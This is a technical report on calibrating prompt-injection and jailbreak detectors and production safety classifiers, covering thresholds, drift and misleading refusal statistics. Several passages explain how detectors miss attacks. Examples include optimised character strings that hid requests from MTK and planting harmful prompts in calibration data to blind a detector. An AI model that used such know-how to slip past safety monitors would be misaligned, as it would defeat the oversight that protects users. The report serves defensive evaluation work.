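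A further experiment varied the text around the planted instruction. ProtectAI gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 inside a document, so a test on bare prompts would overstate how well it detects the same instructions in documents. Length did not cause the drop, since the score was 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding around the instruction and 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary document text. Prompt Guard 2 scored such instructions near zero in every setting.

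### Confident misses

Detectors scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless, so a reviewer who checked only borderline cases would probably miss them too. Biswas measures this with "severity", which is 1 minus the average score of the missed attacks. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever a detector missed at least ten attacks.

This result is partly due to the low thresholds, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.028. A missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, so at a threshold of 0.004 its severity has to be above 0.996. Biswas therefore also compared the missed attacks' scores with the threshold and found that their average was 2 to 30 times lower. Many were well below the threshold, so sending borderline scores to a reviewer would catch only some of the missed attacks.

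A common check on scores would not reveal the problem. Pooled calibration error tests whether scores behave like probabilities, for example whether about 20% of the prompts that score 0.2 are attacks. The tester sorts all N prompts into groups by score. If group b has n_b prompts, then

calibration error = sum over groups of (n_b / N) × |average score − share of attacks|.

Biswas proves that the calibration error can be close to zero even if the detector is confidently wrong about every attack it misses. Within a group, n_b times the difference between the average score and the fraction of attacks equals the sum of the scores minus the number of attacks. A missed attack with a score near zero changes this result by at most 1, so it changes the calibration error by at most 1/N, and m missed attacks add at most m/N. As harmless traffic grows, m/N approaches zero, while severity stays the same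 because it is calculated only from missed attacks. In a service with 1,000,000 prompts, 100 confident misses add at most 0.0001.

For example, the larger Prompt Guard had a pooled calibration error of 0.062 on the scam and misinformation set, which looks acceptable, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The attacks made up about 7% of the set, so they could contribute about 0.06, nearly all of the pooled error. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, they would contribute less than 0.001.

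A detector can have a low calibration error and still raise confident false alarms. Shire and Kim rescaled DeBERTa's scores, which cut its calibration error from 0.0114 to 0.0052. At a threshold of 0.5, the model still flagged 38% of their difficult harmless prompts, the same share as before rescaling.

### Failures that a new threshold can repair

In the face recognition example with two groups, separate thresholds equalised the errors because one group's scores were simply higher than the other's. Detectors can fail in the same way when attacks and harmless prompts both score lower in a new setting. Lowering the threshold fixes this if the two remain well separated, but no threshold can fix it if their scores overlap.

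Biswas tested this by setting each threshold again on harmless prompts from the new setting, still at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Detector and attacks | Missed, old threshold | Harmless flagged, old threshold | Missed, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, jailbreaks | 14% | 1.3% | 14% |
| ProtectAI, changed task | 69% | 39.7% | 99% |
| PG2 larger, scam or misinformation | 22% | 14.5% | 68% |
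| PG2 larger, changed task | 69% | 14.5% | 96% |
| PG2 smaller, changed task | 97% | 2.7% | 100% |

ProtectAI's threshold transferred well to jailbreaks and needed no change. For attacks hidden in documents, the new thresholds brought the false positive rate back to 1% but increased the misses. The old thresholds had caught some of these attacks only because they flagged far too many documents of every kind. On the changed-task attacks, the three detectors had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Fixing these failures requires a different detector or different training.

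Biswas attributes another failure entirely to the threshold. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model used as a judge, estimated whether each text contained an injection. At its frozen threshold it missed 80.5% of the changed-task attacks, but it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents and had an AUROC of 0.909. A lower threshold would therefore catch more attacks and could still keep false positives below 1%.

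It is less clear how much a new threshold would help, because AUROC does not determine the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal standard deviations, an AUROC of 0.909 would put their means 1.89 standard deviations apart, and the judge would still miss about 67% of these attacks at that false positive rate. The real scores may be distributed differently, but the judge could easily still miss most of these attacks with a new threshold.

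Gate's results are more promising. On BIPIA, the collection from which Biswas took the document attacks, Gate's F1 was 80.2% at the shared threshold. It rose to 91.9% with a threshold chosen for BIPIA alone, at a reported false positive rate of 0.0%. Goehausen and Sousa chose that threshold on the same 125 prompts they used to measure the gain, which is therefore probably somewhat overstated. Gate's training data also included other prompts from BIPIA. Still, the result suggests that a detector can separate many of these attacks from harmless documents, and that the shared threshold kept Gate from doing so as well as it could.

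To set a new threshold, an operator needs only harmless prompts from the new setting, which are usually easy to collect. To check whether the detector still catches any attacks at that threshold, the operator also needs examples of the new attacks.

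## Jailbreak detectors moved from test prompts to real users

An operator can set a threshold using only harmless prompts, but the result depends on which harmless prompts are used. Biswas found that frozen thresholds failed when attacks appeared in new kinds of text. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the detectors and attacks the same and changed only the harmless prompts, from a curated collection of instructions to messages real people had typed into chatbots. Thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 5% then gave rates as high as 30%.

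### Reading a model's internal signals

A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A jailbreak may disguise a harmful request in the text but still leave traces in these numbers. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that look for such traces. MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 stored examples, half harmless and half malicious. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model, with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how closely the hidden states point in a direction associated with refusals. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer, using weights learned from MTK's stored examples. For comparison, they also tested windowed perplexity, which uses only the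 text and measures how unpredictable each stretch of it is to a language model.

They ran all five on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attacks came from twelve families. Some add a string of odd characters to a request, while others translate it into Zulu, split it into innocent-looking pieces or wrap it in a persuasive story.

MTK is the main example in the study. At each layer, it sorts the stored examples by their distance from the prompt and finds the k nearest harmless ones. If m_j malicious examples are closer than the j-th of these, the value for that layer is

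r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k,

which is the average rank of the k harmless examples. With k = 3 and 0, 1 and 4 malicious examples ahead of them, the harmless examples rank first, third and seventh, so r is 3.67. An isolation forest, an algorithm for finding unusual data points, then scores how much the sequence of values across layers differs from the sequences of harmless prompts.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported that its detector, MTK, caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 at a false positive rate of 5%. The false positive rate was 2% on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake.

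### A threshold from ten scores

The invented filter from the start of the report shows how the quantile rule for setting thresholds works in practice. It gave ten harmless prompts these scores:

0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.56, 0.74.

With a budget of 10% for false positives, the threshold is the 90% quantile, here the ninth-lowest score, 0.56, and one prompt in ten scores above it. Suppose the filter then goes into a product whose users send harmless prompts with somewhat higher scores:

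0.06, 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.35, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.83.

Three of these are above 0.56, so the false positive rate is 30%. Resetting the threshold on the new scores raises it to 0.70 and brings the rate back to 10%. But the filter then catches only two of the five attacks in the original example, down from three.

### False positives on real prompts

The curated prompts came from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 of them to set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false positive rate stayed close to 5%. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot:

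| False positive rate on ToxicChat | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. Some WildChat prompts contain obvious signs of a jailbreak, but removing those prompts made little difference.

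MTK and the linear probe failed partly because their stored examples include 300 Dolly prompts. Other Dolly prompts resemble these and get low scores, which makes the threshold too low for anyone else's prompts. The face recognition model that Dai and colleagues tested on people from its own training data had a similar problem. GradSafe and windowed perplexity do not use Dolly examples, but their thresholds also transferred badly.

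These results do not directly refute the original claims for MTK. Zhang and colleagues also used ToxicChat in their main evaluation, but their released code omits the procedure for setting the threshold, so Tehabsim and colleagues could not reproduce that test exactly.

### How far chance can move a threshold

A threshold set on only 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat even if the traffic does not change. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore compared their results with an upper bound of about 9%, which a detector should exceed by chance only 5% of the time. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are above that bound.

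The bound follows from counting ranks. Suppose the threshold is the eleventh-highest of the 200 calibration scores, so ten scores lie above it. The 200 scores divide the scale into 201 gaps, and the score of a new harmless prompt from the same population is equally likely to fall into any of them. Eleven gaps lie above the threshold, so the average false positive rate on new prompts is 11/201, or about 5.5%.

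The rate for any particular threshold can be higher or lower. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a fresh calibration set would give a different threshold and therefore a different error rate, even if the tester could measure that rate on unlimited data. If k of n calibration scores lie above the threshold, the true false positive rate follows a beta distribution:

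true rate ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k).

For k = 10 and n = 200, the standard deviation of the rate is 1.6 percentage points. Measuring the rate on 500 new prompts adds an error of about 1.0 point, so the combined standard deviation is 1.9 points. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the exact distribution of the measured rate, including both sources of error. For these numbers, 95% of measured rates fall below about 9%.

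*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports a similar spread in an experiment with a detector of hidden marks in AI output. The developers set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200 samples, tested it on 800 others, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The measured rates ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%. Their standard deviation was 1.8 percentage points, about what the formula predicts.

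More calibration data narrows the range. An operator needs 1,806 harmless prompts to have a 95% chance that the true rate is between 4% and 6%, according to Marques F., and 7,278 for a range of 4.5% to 5.5%.

An operator with little data can instead choose a stricter threshold. *VoteAlign* (2026), which describes a detector of manipulated images, uses a rule that keeps the true rate within budget with a stated probability. If j calibration scores may lie above the threshold, the rule requires

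P(X ≤ j) ≤ δ, where X ~ Binomial(n, α),

and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the budget. With 200 prompts, a 5% budget and δ = 5%, the largest allowed j is four instead of ten. The average false positive rate is then about 2.5%, so the operator gives up some detection in exchange for the guarantee. For a 1% budget, 200 prompts are too few for any threshold to qualify. The minimum is 299, as the rule of 3 would suggest.

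All these calculations assume that the calibration prompts and later traffic come from the same population. A larger sample of Dolly prompts would have made the threshold more precise for Dolly, but it would still have been wrong for ToxicChat. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples no larger than the Dolly sample, the false positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

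### What recalibration repaired and exposed

Recalibrating MTK's thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered its false positive rates on other ToxicChat prompts to 3.2% to 5.4%. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly.

But much of the detectors' apparent success had depended on the extra false positives. MTK's average detection rate over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The linear probe's average fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna.

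The averages also hide large differences between families, as they do between species of fake fingerprint. The most extreme family is SAA, which adds a fixed template and an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. These are MTK's results for SAA with the new thresholds:

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.942 | 0.918 | 0.981 | 0.850 |
| Detection rate | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |

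An attack family can have a high AUROC but a low detection rate if its scores are bunched together. Suppose all SAA attacks have nearly the same score, and 8.2% of harmless prompts score higher. The AUROC is then 0.918, but any threshold that flags fewer than 8.2% of harmless prompts misses every attack. MTK's false positive rate on Llama-3 was 3.2%, so in this example it would detect none of them. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had instead followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have meant a detection rate of about 55% at that false positive rate.

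On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. A small error in the threshold can therefore determine whether the detector catches nearly all the attacks in a family or only a few.

The SAA prompts in the original collection all make the same underlying request, which could explain why their scores are similar. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore combined the SAA template and its added strings with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they removed the added string, MTK caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so on these two models the string hid requests that MTK would otherwise have recognised. The much simpler windowed perplexity method caught every attack in the original SAA family on three of the four models because the added strings are unpredictable. It did badly on most fluent attacks, so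 an operator could use it to supplement MTK but not to replace it.

Some other failures can't be fixed by choosing a better threshold. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.090, which means it usually scored the attacks lower than harmless prompts.

At a stricter false positive limit of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average over the twelve families. MTK caught 17.4% on Llama-3 despite an average AUROC of 0.962. These figures are less certain because only about ten of the 1,000 calibration scores determine each threshold, and the actual false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The average also gives a family with 19 prompts as much weight as one with 500. Neither problem is large enough to make the detectors look adequate at this limit.

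### Changing the stored examples

A detector's scores can change even when its code and the prompts stay the same. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's stored examples at random, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues had published one random setting for each model. By average AUROC, their setting ranked first among the runs on three models and second of 50 on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why, but results for a single setting can overstate a detector's performance.

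To test whether particular examples cause the differences, they replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They set the threshold again each time. The table gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families:

| Stored examples | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
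|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-like replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new examples made MTK catch every SAA attack but fewer of the other attacks. On Mistral, they made it catch fewer of both. An operator who adds examples of the latest attack therefore has to retest every attack family, because the average may not show which ones the detector has stopped catching.

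These experiments have several limits. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading systems, whose internal signals may be easier or harder to read. For some models, Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt the detectors themselves. The experiments also measured whether a detector flags an attack prompt, not whether it prevents harm. In a manual check of 40 responses that an automated judge had called harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on.

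The attackers in the study used published prompts and did not adapt to the detectors, so determined attackers would probably evade detection more often. Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks against particular detectors and found that HiddenDetect caught almost none of them, while MTK still caught 85% on Vicuna.

### When the model underneath changes

A threshold can also fail when the operator updates the language model, even if the users stay the same. A detector that uses the model's hidden states then gets different inputs for the same prompt. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set their thresholds for a 1% false positive rate. They then updated the models without changing the probes or thresholds.

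The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests on public models and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the basic version of Mistral 7B with its instruction-following version. AUROC only fell from 0.917 to 0.911. Scores for harmless and harmful prompts had both risen, as in the face recognition example where one group's scores were all a point higher. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect and cut the detection rate from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC again barely changed, so an operator who checked only AUROC would have missed both failures.

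The repair is simple if the operator has kept the harmless prompts used for calibration. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored prompts with the updated model and set the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. In the nine tests where they tried this, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Detection did not always recover fully. After the large Mistral change, the detection rate was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update. Stored prompts correct only for changes in the model, so the operator needs new prompts if the users have changed too.

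### Scores that stand for false positive rates

A company that supplies a detector to many customers cannot easily ask each of them to choose a new threshold after every update. Cisco, which sells security products, said in a 2026 blog post that it supplies each new version of a detector with a conversion from raw scores to calibrated scores, which correspond to fixed false positive rates. Customers can then keep the same threshold even when the raw scores change.

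The conversion uses only harmless data. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, the technical paper behind the post, starts by sorting the raw scores of n harmless samples. A threshold at the k-th highest score has an average false positive rate of k/(n + 1) on new harmless traffic. With 9,999 samples, the tenth-highest score therefore corresponds to 0.1%. Berlin uses a slightly different formula based on the median, fills in the values between the observed scores, and assigns calibrated scores on a logarithmic scale:

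| Calibrated score | False positive rate | Harmless samples needed | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 160 | Add details to logs |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1,600 | Send an alert |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 16,000 | Block |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 160,000 | |
| 0.85 | 0.001% | 1,600,000 | |

Suppose the tenth-highest of the 9,999 scores for harmless requests is 0.62 in one version and 0.97 in the next. Calibration maps both to 0.50, so a customer who blocks at 0.50 still blocks about one harmless request in 1,000.

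The sample sizes in the table are enough to estimate each rate within about 50% of its value, with 95% confidence. They come from the formula n ≈ 4/(r²p), where p is the false positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error. With r = 0.5, this is 16/p. To estimate a rate within 10% of its value, the operator needs 25 times as many samples.

Berlin tested the method on credit card transactions, not prompts. At a target of 0.01%, the detector flagged 13 of 139,315 legitimate transactions, or 0.0093%. That is close to the target, but the calibration and test transactions were random parts of the same collection. The test shows that the conversion works when harmless traffic stays the same, which is the condition Cisco states, but not how well a conversion made on one company's traffic works for another. A customer whose employees often discuss computer attacks could get many more false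 positives at 0.50 than Cisco intends. Cisco says that operators still need fresh harmless data, drift checks and separate tests of detection. It also warns that a policy combining several detectors needs its own measurement, because their false positives can add up.

OpenAI takes a different approach with its free moderation service, which scores text and images for categories such as harassment, violence and self-harm. Kivlichan's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, which announced the current model in September 2024, says the scores now better represent the probability of a policy violation and will be much more consistent across future models. OpenAI's developer guide is more cautious, saying that the company plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". It also advises developers to treat the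 scores as signals, not automatic decisions to block.

A probability is easier to understand than a false positive rate, but it depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.5 correctly means a 50% chance of a violation on a service where 10% of messages are violations. On a service where only 0.1% of messages are violations, the same evidence would mean a chance of about 0.9%. The false positive rate would be the same on both services if their harmless messages were similar.

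The published results give little help to developers who want to recalibrate. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports only the area under the curve of precision against detection rate for each category, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It includes no thresholds or false positive rates, and the tests date from 2024. Developers therefore have to collect harmless messages from their own service, score them and calculate the quantile.

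### Watching for drift

Even a locally calibrated threshold can become outdated as users find new uses for a product. The simplest warning sign is a change in the share of traffic that the classifier flags. If that share rises from 1% to 3%, either harmless prompts have started to score higher or attacks have increased, and reviewers can tell which by reading a sample of the flagged prompts. An operator can also collect new prompts every month, label them to identify the harmless ones, and compare the classifier's false positive rate on those with the target.

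The share of traffic that a detector flags does not reveal the attacks it misses. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that a new kind of harmful content may leave a classifier's block rate unchanged, because the classifier counts it as ordinary traffic. They trained probes on a safety classifier's hidden states to estimate the chance that each decision was wrong. An alarm goes off when the number of doubtful decisions stays above its normal level.

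They tested this by gradually adding harmful content of a kind the probes had not seen. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but by then the added material typically made up 11.5% of traffic. Many services face far lower rates, of one attack in 1,000 or fewer, and the test does not show whether the monitor would notice a small campaign. Retraining the probes after an alarm also required newly labelled examples. A language model judge labelled these in the test, though human reviewers could do so instead.

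### Attacks in the calibration traffic

Local traffic has no labels, so a calibration set drawn from it may contain attacks. Suppose an operator wants a 1% false positive rate, collects 1,000 recent prompts, and sets the threshold so that ten score above it. If five of those ten are attacks, only five harmless prompts are above the threshold, and the false positive rate is about 0.5%. The threshold is then too high, and the detector misses attacks that it could have caught at a 1% rate. If attacks happened to score lower than harmless prompts, they would make the threshold too low.

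The obvious remedy is to delete the highest scores before setting the threshold, but some of them belong to harmless prompts. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, compared this with having people label the 50 highest-scoring samples and removing only the true outliers, the counterpart of attacks. They used six collections of images in which 3% of the calibration samples were outliers, and aimed for a false positive rate of 1%:

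| Calibration set | False positive rate | Detection, relative to leaving the outliers in |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers left in | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Top 3% of scores deleted | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Top 50 labelled, outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.55 |

Deleting the top scores gave the highest detection rate only because it nearly tripled the permitted false positive rate. Labelling 50 samples worked almost as well as having a perfectly clean set.

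Always flagging the same share of traffic, another way to try to avoid recalibration, fails when the share of attacks changes. In a test by Shire and Kim, harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic during a model update. Keeping the flagged share constant reduced the false positive rate to less than a third of its target and the detection rate to 32% or lower.

An attacker who can add prompts to the calibration set can do more damage. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the detector caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts at the new threshold. Labelling the highest-scoring prompts should also stop this attack if reviewers recognise the harmful ones, because the added prompts raise the threshold only if they score above it. A reviewer who mistakes harmless questions for attacks will set the threshold too low. Zhang and colleagues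 quote one such harmless question, from a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

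## Anthropic's blocking classifiers in production

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has run jailbreak filters on live traffic since May 2025. The first filters targeted only help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic has published refusal rates for several versions, from 44% down to 0.036%, but these rates measure different things. Some of the best-known detection results come from a filter that refused far too much to be usable.

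### Two classifiers and two thresholds

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) described the method. It starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, content explaining school chemistry is permitted, and content on purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model writes questions and answers of both kinds. Other steps translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them as jailbreaks, and the results become training data for two classifiers.

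The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. The answer stops if any estimate exceeds a threshold, so the highest estimate decides the outcome. A long harmless answer has more chances of a false alarm than a short one, just as a stranger with more attempts has more chances to unlock a phone.

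For a version aimed at chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds. They kept the pair that detected the most jailbreaks in their own collection while the whole system stayed within three limits on false positives:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on longer WildChat conversations
- at most 5% on single WildChat prompts
- at most 5 points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful

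With these thresholds, the guarded model blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The 95% includes prompts that the model itself would have refused, so it measures the combined effect of the model and the classifiers.

All 5,681 attempts targeted the same ten questions, so they provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If two attempts at the same question had a correlation of only 0.1, the formula for repeated trials by the same people would make the 5,681 attempts equivalent to about 98 independent ones. The margin of error would then be about 4 percentage points.

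### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Sharma and colleagues also had people attack an earlier prototype, which covered all CBRN weapons. They invited 405 participants, offered up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak, and estimate that the participants spent over 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found a method that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

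| Version | Refusals on Claude.ai | Result against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, CBRN | about 44% | 0.5% of a sample of the participants' prompts succeeded |
| Improved version, CBRN | about 1.74% | fewer of the same prompts succeeded |
| Improved version, chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | under 5% of held-out attempts succeeded |

The 3,000 hours of attacks and the 0.38-point increase both appear in the paper's abstract, but they come from different classifiers at different operating points. The improved CBRN version did better than the prototype on the participants' prompts, at a far lower refusal rate. But the participants had designed those prompts to beat the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may not be representative.

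The 0.38-point increase comes from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals, too few to satisfy the rule of 30. If 19 were a simple count of independent events, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Sharma and colleagues also found a larger increase on questions about chemistry.

### Coverage in the May 2025 safeguards report

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published when the company deployed classifiers of this kind, argues that they met its own standard for models that might help someone make CBRN weapons. Its "coverage" tests measured how much undisguised harmful biology the classifiers recognised. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of one public set of hazardous questions, 72.3% of a set on practical virology, and 100% of the material from an internal trial in which people planned an attack. Anthropic did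 not expect 100% on the public sets because their makers had left out the most dangerous questions. Without agreed labels for what should be blocked, 64.6% could be a poor detection rate or roughly the right one.

The classifiers also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful questions. The report gives no false positive rate for the deployed system alongside these figures. According to the report, the target rate was lower than for the classifiers the public attacked in an earlier challenge, and the deployed classifiers were smaller. Anthropic warns that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than the challenge suggested.

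One experiment did measure false positives. Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But the false positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

A filter can have a rate like that for biologists and still refuse very few requests overall. If one request in 1,000 is an advanced biology question and the filter wrongly flags 20% of those questions, these errors add only 0.02 percentage points to the refusal rate on all traffic.

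### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the separate input classifier with an "exchange" classifier, which judges an answer together with the prompt that led to it. It also added a first stage to reduce computation. In the final version, a linear probe reads the model's internal activations as it answers and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag there only uses some extra computing time.

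Cunningham and colleagues chose the thresholds for the first three systems in the table so that the classifier that decides on refusals would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They then measured refusals on Anthropic's own traffic. They also paid people to look for serious vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that obtain detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Refusal rate on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found |
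|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final version, with probe | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The refusal rates on real traffic stayed below the 0.1% target, so the thresholds transferred well in that respect. The jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested went far over their targets. WildChat was a cautious choice for calibration because its real conversations include some jailbreak attempts.

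There is weaker evidence that the final version is the most robust. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and at most one about 12% of the time. The comparison is also valid only if the attackers were equally skilled. Experts outside the paid programme did find methods that worked against the two-stage system on all the questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

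The figure of 0.050% comes from a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored live traffic without acting on it. It is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design. That is a fairer comparison than the one they make with the previous year's 0.38%, which suggests that refusals fell by 87%. The 0.38% was an increase over an unguarded model, counted conversations and covered only chemical weapons, while the 0.050% is a total, counts individual queries and covers all CBRN weapons.

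### Refusals that are correct

A refusal rate on real traffic includes attacks that the filter was right to stop. Write R for the refusal rate, b for the base rate of attacks, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate. Then

R = bD + (1 − b)F, so F = (R − bD) / (1 − b).

For a rare kind of attack, the refusal rate is in effect an upper limit on the false positive rate. How far below the limit the true rate lies depends on the base rate, which nobody outside the company knows. With R at 0.05% and D at an assumed 90%, a million requests might divide up like this:

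| Share of requests that are attacks | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 491 | 0.049% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 410 | 0.041% | 18% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 450 | 50 | 0.005% | 90% |

The same published refusal rate could therefore come from a filter whose refusals are nearly all mistaken or nearly all correct. Anthropic could find out which by having reviewers label a sample of the refused requests, but none of the published refusal rates comes with a breakdown of correct and mistaken refusals.

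Summaries often skip this step. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals "on harmless queries", although the sample consisted of all kinds of conversations. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* describes it as roughly 1 in 260 legitimate queries wrongly flagged. Mistakenly treating the whole sample as harmless probably makes little difference here, since attempts to make chemical weapons are surely much rarer than 1 in 260. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it could matter a great deal. Replacing conversations with queries matters at either rate.

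### Requests, conversations and users

Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot and make five requests in each. A filter wrongly refuses 25 of the 50,000 requests. Those errors could fall on 25 different people, or they could all fall on one microbiologist, who would have every request refused in five conversations.

| | Share of requests refused | Share of conversations affected | Share of users affected |
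|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall on 25 people | 0.05% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Errors fall on one person | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The first filter has an error rate of 0.05%, 0.25% or 2.5%, depending on the denominator. The rate per request is the same whether the filter slightly inconveniences many people or makes the product useless for a few. The number of users affected and the number of refusals per affected user would distinguish the two cases.

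The choice of denominator could account for the whole gap between 0.38% and 0.05%. If a filter refuses each request independently with a probability of 0.05%, and each conversation has about eight requests, then about 0.4% of conversations contain at least one refusal. Real refusals probably cluster by topic, which would make the effect smaller. Readers cannot correct for it without knowing how long the conversations are and how the refusals cluster.

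### Biology questions on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader classifiers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Distillation means training a competing model on another model's answers. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable.

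That figure uses yet another denominator, the number of sessions. If up to 5% of sessions included a switch, and each session had 20 requests with the same independent chance of triggering one, the filter would have flagged up to about 0.26% of requests. A session of agentic coding may include hundreds of requests, which would make the rate per request even lower. The rate for a biologist's sessions would be very different from the average.

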